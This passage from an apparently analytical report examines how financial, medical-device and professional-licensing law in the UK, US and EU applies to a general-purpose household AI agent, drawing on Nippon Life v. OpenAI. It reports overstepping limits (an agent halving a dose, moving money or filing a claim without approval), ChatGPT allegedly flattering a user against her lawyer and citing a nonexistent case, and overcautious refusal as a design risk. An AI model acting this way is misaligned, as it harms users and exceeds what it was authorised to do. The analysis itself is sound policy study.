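Step 1 may need permission in the UK, even though it seems the most harmless. Whether it does depends on how the agent gets the statements, not on what it does with them. A supplier that thinks of its product as a filing assistant could easily miss this.

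In step 2, the agent would probably stay outside both regimes if it suggested only that she keep less in cash. Once it names a fund, it is advising on a particular investment.

Step 3 raises the harder problem of whose act the loan application is. An AI system has no legal personality, so the application must be the act of the woman, the supplier or both. A browser that fills in her address on a lender's form does not make the browser's maker a credit broker, and a supplier could argue that its agent is only a more capable browser. That argument is convincing if she chose the lender and asked for help with the form, but much less convincing if the agent compared twenty lenders, picked one and sent her details, as a broker does. For the lesser kinds of credit broking, it is also unclear whether a general subscription counts as a fee.

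The transfer is closer to the line between help and execution that the FCA had in mind. In the UK, starting a payment from an account at another company's bank is itself a payment service. In the US, federal rules on electronic transfers generally do not treat a transfer as unauthorised if the customer gave their login details to the person who made it, unless the customer had told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. If the supplier counts as that person, the woman might have to bear the loss from a transfer she never wanted.

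### Do activity rules cope best with agents?

The case for activity rules is that they depend on what was done. Mills calls the activity-based foundation of the UK perimeter "broadly sound" because it applies whether the firm is a bank, a technology company or a dentist. UK Finance (2025), the banking industry's trade body, had similarly argued that agentic AI does not, in principle, need different treatment, although it conceded that greater autonomy and opacity bring particular risks. Comparison with the AI Act supports this view. Under the Act, a provider might keep an agent out of the high-risk category by consistently excluding a use, but under activity rules an introduction to a lender still counts as an introduction even if the provider's marketing never mentions credit.

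Anyone who carries out a regulated activity needs a licence first. An adviser applies for one because she intends to give advice. The supplier of a general-purpose agent may intend only that the agent be useful, and learn only afterwards, if at all, that it has recommended a fund or arranged a loan. By then the supplier has already broken the general prohibition, and a later application can't undo that.

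This reply is weaker than it seems because, as with the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, the supplier does not need to predict each step. It can give its agent a few hundred household tasks and see which regulated activities the agent carries out. For each activity, the supplier can then obtain permission, hand the work to an authorised partner or block the activity. The general prohibition gives the supplier a good reason to do this before launch, and the FCA offers testing through its AI Lab.

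The practical burden matters more than the legal argument. Advice, credit and payments each have their own permissions and conduct rules, and a supplier that offered its agent in thirty countries would face thirty sets of them. Blocking regulated tasks would cost less, but a crude block would stop the agent from explaining a pension statement to someone who has no other help. Only about 9% of UK consumers receive traditional financial advice, according to Mills, so overcautious agents would mostly harm people who can't afford an adviser.

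Activity rules also have gaps. An agent can heavily influence someone's finances without recommending anything, for example by giving general information about three savings products in a certain order or leaving one out. Mills expects this influence to grow as AI companies experiment with referral fees and paid placement. Parliament chose to leave general information outside the regulatory perimeter, but that choice made more sense when the information came from newspaper writers who knew nothing about the individual reader.

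UK law therefore covers the agent's actions in most of steps 2 and 3, but it is uncertain whether anyone can enforce it. Mills recommended that, within three to six months of July 2026, the FCA review general-purpose models outside the perimeter. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law or keep the current approach. In October the FCA said it was incorporating six of his recommendations into existing work, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026).

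### Enforcement so far

The FCA says it can step in, and will if necessary, where a company offers regulated services without authorisation. In their accounts of the November statement, Stan and Albu mention no such action against the supplier of a general-purpose agent. In the US, the SEC's early AI cases concerned companies that overstated what their technology did, which is almost the opposite of an AI company giving investment advice and denying it. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI.

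A lack of cases would not be surprising even if breaches were common. A traditional unlicensed adviser leaves evidence such as brochures, client lists and commission payments. An agent's recommendation may exist only in one user's chat history, and the user has no reason to complain while the investment is rising. If the user does complain, the supplier can point to terms of use that forbid relying on the agent for financial advice, and a regulator would need the logs to see what the agent recommended.

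Mills told the *Financial Times* that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up with AI (PYMNTS, *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance*, 2026). His review suggests giving the FCA direct powers under consumer and competition law, and tools aimed at specific activities that do not require full authorisation. The FCA could start more modestly by buying ordinary subscriptions to the leading agents, giving each the same bank statements and recording how many name a fund or apply for a loan.

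## When does an agent's help count as medicine or legal practice?

A financial regulator can usually start from what an agent did, such as introducing a borrower to a lender. But medical device law depends on what a product's maker intends it for, and the rules on practising medicine or law depend on whether the person doing the work has a licence. Both tests fit a general-purpose agent badly. In the household example, the agent's suggestion of a lower dose could fall outside US device law because nobody sold the agent as a medical product. An agent also cannot hold a licence, and US courts have yet to settle whether a company practises law when its general-purpose AI drafts a user's court documents.

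### How the FDA works out a product's purpose

The FDA can look beyond a maker's own account of what its product is for. Under 21 CFR 801.4, intended use depends on the "objective intent" of the people responsible for the labelling, which the agency can infer from what they say and how they design and distribute the product. It can also consider whether the maker knows that customers use the product for something its labels and advertisements never mention.

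The FDA can consider a wider range of evidence than the AI Act, which defines intended purpose by the provider's own materials. OpenAI knows that many people ask ChatGPT about their health. When it launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it invited users to connect their medical records but said that the service was not for diagnosis or treatment. Despite that statement, the FDA could consider what the service tells people about their records. However, a supplier's knowledge that some users ask its agent about their medicines is only one piece of evidence, and does not establish that the supplier intends the agent to treat anyone.

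Calling a product a wellness tool offers limited protection. In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its policy on low-risk wellness products, and some wearables that estimate blood pressure can now qualify as such. But National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026) explains that a product does not qualify if its labelling or functions refer to specific diseases, guide treatment or prompt a particular clinical action. An agent that told the woman to walk more would probably qualify, but one that told her to take less of a medicine would not.

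### Software for clinicians and software for patients

Congress also excluded some software that helps clinicians make decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency issued on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not process medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as a continuous glucose monitor.
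2. It works with medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not mainly rely on the software.

Small differences in what software does can determine whether the FDA enforces its device rules. The agency does not intend to enforce them against software that recommends a particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider, if that is the only clinically appropriate option and the software meets the other conditions. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, the FDA will regulate it as a device. Using a language model does not by itself determine whether the rules are enforced. In the FDA's transcript of a March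 briefing, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official explains that software using such a model may meet the fourth condition if a clinician can check the reasons for its advice.

Software that advises patients fails the third condition, however well it explains its advice. One of the FDA's examples is a program that calculates a diabetic patient's mealtime insulin from what she eats, her blood glucose and her planned activity. The program is a device because it does not advise a professional, and it also fails the fourth condition because the decision is urgent.

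The woman's agent would fail in the same way. Her medical letters count as medical information, so the agent could meet the first two conditions if the folder contained no scans. But it gives its suggestion to her, and no professional reviews it.

That does not automatically make the agent a device, because the four conditions are exceptions to a definition that still requires an intended medical use. The FDA writes in the guidance that software functions that give recommendations to patients "meet the definition of a device". This makes more sense as a statement about software offered for that purpose, since a literal reading would include any assistant that answers a question about treatment. The FDA also chooses not to enforce the device rules against some lower-risk software for patients, so a function can be a device and still face no requirements in practice.

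### The FDA's questions about generative AI

The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* is a discussion paper from 18 August 2026. It is not guidance and proposes no policy change. The agency leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas.

The FDA lists uncertainty about the bounds of intended use among the risks of generative AI medical devices, according to RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*. Unlike older software, which takes a fixed set of inputs, a generative tool accepts almost any request, may perform several subtasks to answer it, and can respond differently to similar prompts, as Hall Render explains in *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026).

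The FDA is considering two scales for assessing risk. One measures how independently a function acts. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) lists its four levels: giving information without directing the user, directing an action, acting under a professional's supervision, and acting autonomously. The other scale measures the harm a wrong output could cause. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) reports that the FDA puts advice on hydrocortisone for poison ivy near the bottom of this scale and advice on adjusting long-acting insulin near the top, although both are only words.

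The FDA treats directiveness as a matter of degree. A specific and personal answer can direct someone without using the word "should", and the agency notes that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) highlights conversations that start with general information and become more directive. Suppose the woman's agent explains what her medicine does, then mentions that some patients take less of it, then works out what she would save on half the dose. Each message might pass as information, but together they steer her towards a particular dose.

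For agents, the FDA asks how autonomy, tool use, human oversight and chains of related actions should affect the standards a device must meet. It also asks whether a device needs more evaluation if people have fewer chances to review what it does. Innolitics describes ten proposed elements of testing. In the one for agents, testers would check whether an agent plans safely, notices errors in its tools and stops for a human before doing something irreversible. In another, they would check whether a device stays within its scope during a long conversation, and a device that refuses too much would also fail.

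These ideas would help the FDA examine a medical agent, but they apply only if a function counts as a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the agency does not explain when a generative AI function becomes a device. According to Hall Render, the FDA suggests that its authority may not cover coordinating care or writing clinical notes, but may cover an agent that controls another device or takes a clinically significant action. A household agent that halved a repeat prescription order would arguably be taking such an action, though this is harder to argue for an agent that only suggested the change.

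The most contested idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This could suit an agent whose tasks nobody can list in advance. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, strongly supports this approach because tests before release measure only one version of a product. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested similar arrangements before but has been reluctant to adopt them. Caution is reasonable because monitoring detects a wrong dose only after a patient has received it. Comments closed on 19 October 2026, and Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

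### UpDoc, a device that fits the rules

UpDoc helps adults with type 2 diabetes manage their insulin. Its maker describes it as the first medical device software to let patients talk to a large language model. The company announced the FDA's clearance in June 2026, but McGuireWoods' *A Pathway for Clinical AI Developers Opens* dates the clearance letter to 23 December 2025.

The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* shows that UpDoc adjusts insulin doses only within limits and rules set by a clinician. It is available only on prescription. The clinician enters the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the blood glucose targets, the rules for adjusting the dose, and instructions for readings that are too high or too low. The patient reports readings, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and a cloud application calculates the next instruction from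 the clinician's settings. DHInsights confirms that the language model does not determine whether the dose changes.

The company relied on usability tests with patients and clinicians, software documentation and UpDoc's similarity to an existing product, the d-Nav System, and did not submit a clinical study. The FDA also approved a plan for future changes, such as adding languages, new insulin products or other ways to enter readings. The company must test each change, and the dose calculation must remain deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose.

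UpDoc can talk to patients fairly freely because a clinician has already made the medical decision. The woman's agent has no such instructions from a clinician. It would choose which medicine to look at, why to change the dose and what the new dose should be, and its reason would be to save money. UpDoc is good evidence that the FDA can regulate a conversational tool with a narrow purpose, but the same method would not work for an agent that could suggest changing any medicine in the folder.

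### Device law in Europe

Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, too, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The manufacturer's labels, instructions, promotional materials and clinical evaluation determine the intended purpose. The recitals exclude general-purpose software, even when people use it in a health care setting.

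The Court of Justice applied an earlier version of this definition in *Snitem* (2017), a French case about prescribing software. It held that a function that uses a patient's own data to detect excessive doses and dangerous combinations of medicines is a medical device, even though the software does not act on the patient's body. An agent offered for checking doses would be hard to distinguish from that software. But if an agent began checking doses on its own, its supplier could argue that it never intended a medical purpose. Whether the agent is a device also matters for the product route in Annex I of the AI Act.

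### Practising medicine without a licence

US states license people who practise medicine, while the FDA regulates products. New York, for example, defines the practice as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. A neighbour who read the woman's letters and charged her a fee for telling her to halve her dose could break such a law. The UK has no general ban on unlicensed practice. It punishes people who falsely claim to be registered doctors and restricts particular acts, such as prescribing.

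Legislatures wrote US licensing laws for people, so it is unclear whether a company practises medicine when its agent gives the advice a doctor would. The law firm McGuireWoods expects these laws to keep clinical AI in a supporting role, with a clinician making the diagnosis or choosing the treatment. That prediction is realistic for hospitals, whose clinicians could lose their licences, but less convincing for a personal agent used at home, where no licensed person is involved.

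A 2025 Illinois law bars companies from offering therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Licensed therapists may use AI for administrative work but may not let it make therapeutic decisions, and each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The FDA's outside advisers showed similar caution at a 2025 meeting, where they hesitated to recommend a hypothetical prescription chatbot for major depression for higher-risk patients without a clinician's oversight, RAPS reports.

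An injured user can also sue without proving that anyone practised medicine. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism. Such a claim depends on the harm and its cause, so it would work the same way if the user had originally asked about his finances, though it comes too late to prevent the injury.

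### Legal information and legal advice

As Pierga (2026) explains in *GPT, Esquire*, every US jurisdiction restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers. The restrictions exist to protect the public from incompetent advice and to preserve the integrity of the legal system. People may represent themselves, and anyone may give them general legal information. An unlicensed person usually violates these restrictions by applying the law to someone else's particular situation.

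A court website provides information when it lists filing deadlines, but a person gives advice when they read a claimant's settlement agreement, tell her it is invalid and draft a motion against it. An AI model can move from information to advice in a single reply, because the user supplies the facts of her case and the model responds to them.

Pierga argues that a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did for Dela Torre, the claimant in the Nippon case, would probably have been practising law illegally. She relies on *Togstad v. Vesely, Otto, Miller & Keefe* (1980), in which the Minnesota Supreme Court held that a lawyer-client relationship forms when someone seeks and receives a lawyer's advice in circumstances where a reasonable person would rely on it. *Togstad* supports her argument only indirectly, because it was about when a real lawyer owes duties to a client.

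In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, the lawyer Eran Kahana looks instead at what a company built its system to do and to refuse. Kahana argues that a system can be practicing law even if its answers are accurate and carry disclaimers, and that OpenAI's mistake was to build one that would not refuse. This test would suit general-purpose agents because someone could apply it before an agent had harmed anybody. But it would be hard to decide what an agent must refuse, and one that declined every question about a user's own case would be little more useful than a book of legal forms.

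### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

A lawsuit by the insurer Nippon Life against OpenAI is among the first to test these rules on a general-purpose AI. Much of the story still rests on allegations in Nippon's complaint.

Graciela Dela Torre claimed long-term disability benefits under a Nippon policy. In January 2024 she settled the claim and signed a release, and the court dismissed her case with prejudice, so she could not bring it again. A year later she suspected errors and asked her lawyer to reopen the case, but he reminded her of the release. She uploaded his correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and it answered that he was. She then fired him and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case.

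The judge denied the motion on 13 February 2025, according to National Law Review. Dela Torre had filed a new lawsuit the day before. Citing the complaint, ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that she filed 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices and statements in the first case with ChatGPT's help. For the second case, Zeller, in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, counts 44 motions and related documents, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One of the documents cited a case that does not exist.

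Nippon sued OpenAI in Chicago's federal court on 4 March 2026. It makes three claims:

- **Interference with a contract:** ChatGPT induced Dela Torre to break her settlement.
- **Abuse of process:** OpenAI helped her to misuse the courts with filings that had no proper purpose.
- **Unlicensed practice of law:** ChatGPT gave her legal advice and drafted her documents, although nobody had admitted it to practise in any state.

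Nippon wants $300,000 in compensation, roughly what it says the filings cost it, and $10 million in punitive damages. It also asks the court to declare that OpenAI broke Illinois law. According to AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*, Nippon also seeks a permanent injunction against ChatGPT giving legal advice to individuals, which would affect far more people than the damages.

OpenAI moved to dismiss the case on 18 May 2026. It argued that ChatGPT does not practise law because it is a program, not a person, and has no legal expertise to apply, according to The Law Reporters' *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice* (2026). OpenAI said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT as a tool, and that the judge in her own cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It also pointed out that users agree not to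 treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice.

*Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026), dated 9 October 2026, describes the case as still pending. There is no reported ruling on OpenAI's motion.

### Can a company practise law through software?

Kalish accuses OpenAI of contradicting itself, because it praises ChatGPT for helping people who have no lawyer and then describes it as a program that predicts words. Both statements can be true, since a book of legal forms can be useful without knowing anything. They are harder to reconcile when the program reads one woman's letters and tells her that her lawyer is deceiving her.

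Nippon's better answer is that it has sued OpenAI, not ChatGPT. It argues that a manufacturer is responsible for its tool, that OpenAI showed the necessary intent through the way it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about Dela Torre's conversations because it monitors chats. Nippon has also cited OpenAI's report on the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described its agents in that report as "hyperfocused" on a goal and taking deliberate steps towards it. Nippon contrasts this description with the account of ChatGPT in OpenAI's motion.

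An older case about software helps Nippon on this point. In *In re Reynoso* (2007), a federal appeals court considered a website that prepared bankruptcy papers, using software that chose which legal exemptions a customer should claim. The court attributed those choices to the website's owner and held that the owner had practised law without a licence. But the website did only one kind of legal work, and its owner knew exactly what customers would use it for, whereas ChatGPT answers questions about almost anything.

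Nippon may also have chosen the wrong statute. The Illinois Attorney Act, which dates from the mid-1800s, bars unlicensed people from practising law. A separate Act of 1917 bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers the 1917 Act the obvious fit, but Nippon did not rely on it. If the judge accepts that only a person can break the older Act, the ruling might not protect companies from claims under the 1917 Act.

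Zeller expects the other two claims to matter more, because they concern a company's responsibility for foreseeable harm that comes about through a user's actions. They also suit Nippon's position better, since licensing rules mainly protect clients and Nippon is the client's opponent. However, both claims, interference with a contract and abuse of process, usually require some knowledge or intent, which OpenAI says a language model cannot have. Even if Nippon won on every claim, the case would not establish how the law treats an agent that starts legal work by itself, because Dela Torre asked for every document.

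### Chatbots that pose as professionals

Some state legislators have tried to adapt licensing rules to AI. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI systems from using titles or phrases that suggest a licensed health professional is giving the advice. The law targets a real deception and is fairly easy to enforce, because an investigator can check a chatbot's messages for such wording. It would not affect the agent in the household example, which never claims to be a doctor.

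A New York bill, S7263, went further by proposing to make a chatbot's owner liable for harm from a substantive answer if an unlicensed person would have committed a crime by giving the same answer. The bill covered law, medicine and several other professions, and an owner could not avoid liability by telling users that they were talking to a machine. In effect, the rule would depend on the activity rather than the status of whoever performs it, so a court would no longer need to decide whether software can be an unlicensed person. However, suppliers might respond by refusing any question close to a profession's work.

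Developers have their own rules. OpenAI's usage policy bars people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon alleges that OpenAI did not prohibit reliance on ChatGPT for legal advice until 29 October 2025, long after Dela Torre's first filings. News reports at the time suggested that ChatGPT would stop giving such advice, but Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's health work, replied that the rule was not new and the model's behaviour had not changed.

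His reply suggests that the policy restricts what users may do with ChatGPT more than what ChatGPT will say. Such a policy may help OpenAI in court, but it does little to protect someone who never asked for medical advice. The woman with the folder could not have broken the rule on purpose, and she might not realise that her agent had given her the kind of advice it covers. To make the policy effective, OpenAI would have to train the agent to recognise or block tailored advice, and then publish how often this worked.

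### Steps 4 and 5 of the household task

In step 4, the agent reads the woman's medical letters and suggests a lower dose. In step 5, it drafts and files a claim against her disability insurer. The table applies to a supplier that has no medical or legal licence and sells the agent for general household tasks.

| What the agent does | US | England and Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Explains what the medicine is for | Probably information only | Information only |
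| Suggests a lower dose | Unclear under both device law and state medical licensing | Not a device unless the supplier intends a medical purpose; no general ban on the advice |
| Explains how to sue an insurer | Legal information | Outside the reserved activities |
| Assesses her claim and drafts it | Unlicensed practice in most states if a person did it; unsettled for an AI company | Drafting for her to use as her own is probably allowed |
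| Files the claim after she has checked and signed it | She is representing herself, but the drafting question remains | She is conducting her own case |
| Files the claim without her approval | Breaks federal signature rules; the supplier is most exposed here | The supplier may be conducting litigation unlawfully |

The suggestion in step 4 falls into the clearest gap in coverage. If the supplier had advertised help with prescriptions, the FDA would have good grounds to treat that function as a device, and the four conditions would not exempt it. But this supplier advertised help with household paperwork, and the agent turned to the medicine only because it was expensive. The FDA could argue that the supplier knew its agent often gave such advice, so the outcome might depend on a record of earlier conversations, which would come too late to help the first patient who received the suggestion.

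Step 5 depends much more on what happens at filing. US federal courts require people without a lawyer to sign their filings personally. In England and Wales, the claimant or her legal representative must sign a statement that the facts in the claim are true, and anyone who signs without honestly believing them can be punished for contempt of court. These rules already work for agents because they make the woman read and adopt the claim, whether a person, a form book or a language model drafted it.

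If an agent filed the claim without asking her, the objection would be much the same as in *Robb v. Smith* (1841), where the Illinois Supreme Court refused to accept as valid a court document signed by a litigant's unlicensed human agent. In England and Wales, the test under *Mazur* is who takes responsibility, so the supplier would be in a stronger position if the woman had decided to sue. If the agent chose to start the case and ran it for her, nobody with the right to conduct litigation would have taken responsibility.

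A supplier can avoid most of the legal risk in step 5 by stopping the agent before it files anything. Step 4 has no similar point at which to stop the agent, because the suggestion is complete as soon as the agent writes it.

### Protection and access

The Illinois court explained in 1841 that the limit on who may represent a litigant protected him against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". This reason applies at least as strongly to AI. Jonah Perlin, a law professor at Georgetown whom Pierga interviewed, warns that AI can make a filing look convincing even when it is factually wrong, and a person without legal training is poorly equipped to notice. The litigant also bears the penalty. Pierga reports that a Missouri court ordered one self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over an appeal with invented case law, and that another in Michigan had to pay $2,900.

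Bad filings also burden opponents and courts. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers. Some of those filings will be better than the same people would have written alone, so the figure does not measure harm. But an opponent has to answer even a bad motion, and a chatbot can produce dozens of them at almost no cost to the user.

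But many people have no lawyer. According to Pierga, people representing themselves brought half of the new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, many because they could not afford a lawyer. Perlin believes that AI, on balance, gives people access to the legal system that they would not otherwise have. Lawyers also have an interest in the restrictions. Kalish describes how corporations began to compete with lawyers in the late 1800s by doing legal work without them. Illinois then banned corporations from practicing law in 1917.

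The same conflict arises without AI. Upsolve, a New York non-profit, wanted to train volunteers who were not lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. In 2022, a federal judge stopped the state from enforcing its licensing rules against the programme because they restricted speech. An appeals court set that order aside in 2025 and told the judge to apply a less demanding test. A company whose agent advises on every area of law cannot count on free speech to protect it when even trained volunteers with a short script still face legal uncertainty.

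Dela Torre's case is a poor example of the lack of access to lawyers, because she had a lawyer whose advice was apparently right, and ChatGPT allegedly helped persuade her to reject it. An injunction that stopped ChatGPT from advising individuals would also stop it from helping a woman whose insurer has wrongly refused to pay and who, unlike Dela Torre, can't find a lawyer because her claim is small.

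England already has a narrower solution. In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to help businesses recover small unpaid debts through the courts. The system needs the client's approval before each step and may not propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk that it would invent material. Named solicitors remain accountable for the work. Like UpDoc, the firm offers help with one kind of problem under a licensed person's responsibility, so it can make that help cheaper but would not take on the rest of the woman's household task.

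In medicine, too much caution can also do harm. The FDA proposes to count unnecessary referrals to emergency care against a device, and an agent that refused to explain a medical letter would be useless to many of the people who most need an agent's help. The agent in the household example could cut the woman's spending without changing her dose. It could check whether a cheaper generic version of the medicine exists and draft a question for her pharmacist, who is licensed to answer it.

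## What happens when one task falls under several regulators?

No single UK regulator could supervise the whole household task. The FCA would deal with the fund and the loan, other bodies with the dose and the court claim, and the data protection regulator with the personal information in every step. The UK's main digital regulators agree that existing law applies to personal AI agents. That law works fairly well when several duties apply at once, but less well when a combination of steps causes the harm, because each regulator may see only its own part.

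### The UK's reliance on existing regulators

The UK has no general AI law. In a 2023 white paper and a 2025 action plan, the government left AI mainly to existing regulators, who apply shared principles in their own sectors. Ministers wrote to 19 regulators in sectors such as life sciences, financial services and law, asking each to publish a plan for supporting safe AI innovation and to report on its progress every year, according to *How will regulators support safe AI-powered innovation*, a page from the UK's science and business departments (DSIT and DBT). In the template for the letter, *How will regulators enable safe AI-powered innovation*, Kendall and Kyle (2026) linked the request to economic growth. Nineteen separate plans would not by themselves establish who should act when an agent moves from one regulator's field into another's.

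The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) does some of that coordination. Its members are the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which also enforces consumer law, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator (ICO) and the communications regulator, Ofcom. The forum has no enforcement powers, so any enforcement action has to come from one of the four.

### From a foresight paper to a letter to ministers

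On 31 March 2026 the DRCF published its foresight paper on agents, with a warning that readers should not treat it as policy. At that time, the DRCF considered that most agents in use needed close supervision and handled only a few steps, such as submitting an expense claim. It illustrated the regulatory problem with an imaginary shop assistant. A large retailer's agent recommends products, answers complaints, books deliveries and issues refunds, and it can place orders within a spending limit. This one agent could involve all four regulators:

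- **The ICO**, if the agent makes significant decisions about customers, such as whether to offer them credit, with no meaningful human involvement.
- **The FCA**, if it recommends store credit or insurance.
- **Ofcom**, if it searches several websites for an item that is out of stock. The agent might then count as a search service under the Online Safety Act, and its provider would have to assess the risk of users encountering fraud or content harmful to children.
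- **The CMA**, if it wrongly affects someone's refund, steers customers away from rivals' offers or colludes with competitors on price.

By the autumn, companies were preparing to sell personal agents to the British public, and the regulators became more direct. In early October the ICO announced that ten AI developers had changed how they handled personal data. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) quotes the ICO's Richard Nevinson as saying that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance". The four regulators had already written in March that an agent's autonomy does not diminish an organisation's responsibility to obey the law.

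The regulators followed this on 30 October with the DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), a joint statement on their work on personal agents and how existing law applies to these agents. On 16 November they wrote to the Chancellor, two other secretaries of state and the Minister for AI. The DRCF (2026) describes the letter as an update on the regulators' joint work and on what they expect of companies launching these products. The regulators also complained in the letter that engagement by firms "has not been consistently early or open", though some had approached them early (quoted in Loosemore's *Latest Agentic Score*, 2026).

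The complaint matters because sector-based regulation depends heavily on companies approaching the right regulators. A bank already has a supervisor at the FCA, but the supplier of a general-purpose agent may have no licence or supervisor anywhere. It may discuss payments with the FCA and not think to ask anyone about medicine. The FCA published its own statement on agents eight days after the letter.

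### Fields outside the forum

The DRCF's members do not regulate medicine or legal services. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medicines and medical devices, the General Medical Council registers doctors, and the General Pharmaceutical Council registers pharmacists in Great Britain. In England and Wales, the Legal Services Board oversees the bodies that regulate lawyers, including the Solicitors Regulation Authority. The DRCF's 2025 request for evidence, the *Call for Views*, did ask about sector-specific concerns with agents, and gave legal services as an example.

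The table shows who might have a role in each step of the household task in England if the supplier has no financial, medical or legal licence.

| Step | DRCF members | Bodies outside the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting bank statements | ICO; FCA if the agent collects them from her online accounts | None |
| Recommending an investment fund | ICO, FCA | None |
| Applying for a loan and moving money | ICO, FCA; possibly Ofcom and the CMA | None |
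| Suggesting a lower dose | ICO; possibly the CMA | MHRA, if the agent is a medical device |
| Drafting and filing a court claim | ICO; possibly the CMA | The court; prosecutors, if the supplier unlawfully conducts litigation |

The table does not include the professional regulators. The General Medical Council can discipline a doctor who suggests a dangerous dose, but not the supplier of an agent that does the same, because the supplier is not on its register.

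Public services are also largely outside the forum's work. Loosemore, a former senior official in the Government Digital Service, says the regulators understandably concentrate on consumers. As far as he knows, the government has published no position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. If the woman's agent applied for a disability benefit instead of suing her insurer, the department paying the benefit would have to decide for itself how to treat the application.

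### Overlap

When regulators overlap, several duties apply to the same action, as with the loan application. The agent searches several websites to find a lender, so Ofcom might regard it as a search service. It reads the woman's bank statements, which is the ICO's concern. It sends her details to a lender, which may be credit broking. If the agent favours that lender because the lender pays the supplier a fee, and doesn't tell her, the supplier may also be breaking consumer law.

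These duties are compatible. The supplier can protect her data, obtain an FCA licence, check for fraudulent lenders and disclose the fee. Overlap is therefore mostly a problem of cost and organisation. The law firm Ashurst advises companies to assess their exposure to all the relevant regulators when designing an agent, because separate compliance teams will not work for a product that crosses their boundaries. A large AI company can afford this. A start-up will find it harder, and firms in the forum's innovation hub told the DRCF that data protection rules alone could take a lot of time to navigate.

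One safeguard will not always satisfy every duty. Suppose that the lender's own system rejects the woman automatically. For decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, the ICO advises an organisation to tell people that it uses an automated system, let them contest the decision and allow for meaningful human intervention, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog. Even if the woman pressed "approve" before her agent submitted the form, that does not count as human involvement in the lender's decision.

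Overlap can make it harder for the woman to complain. The DRCF expects that, as agents deal with one another more, people may struggle to identify which organisation to contact. She might complain to the lender, the agent's supplier, the Financial Ombudsman Service or the ICO, and each could reasonably tell her that part of the problem is someone else's responsibility.

### Conflict

Rules conflict when obeying one makes it harder to obey another, and this is most likely to happen with record-keeping. A supplier with an FCA licence would have to keep records of its investment advice, and complete records would make that advice easier for a regulator to check. But a complete log of the household task would contain bank statements, medical letters and a draft lawsuit. Under data protection law, an organisation should hold no more personal data than it needs, for no longer than necessary.

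The same tension exists within data protection law, since the ICO expects organisations both to keep traceable logs of what their agents do and to minimise the data they use. Regulated companies have not settled what to do. In the podcast *AI compliance*, Diana, Craparo and colleagues (2026) discuss when chatbot exchanges and agent activity become records that a business must keep. One of them says the question is still open after two years.

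UK law resolves most of the conflict. An organisation may keep personal data that another law requires it to keep, even if a customer invokes the right to erasure. This exception covers only the records that the other law requires. The supplier would need to show why the fund suited the woman's income and savings, but would not need to keep her medical letters to do so. It could store the parts of the log separately, with different retention periods, and record that the agent opened a letter without copying its contents.

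The drawback of this solution is that the missing letter would be the main evidence if someone later investigated the suggestion of a lower dose. The problem is worse if the supplier has no licence, because it may not accept that it must keep financial records and can cite privacy as a good reason to delete everything after a month. The FCA might then be unable to find out whether the agent had given regulated advice.

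### Purpose limitation and the medical letters

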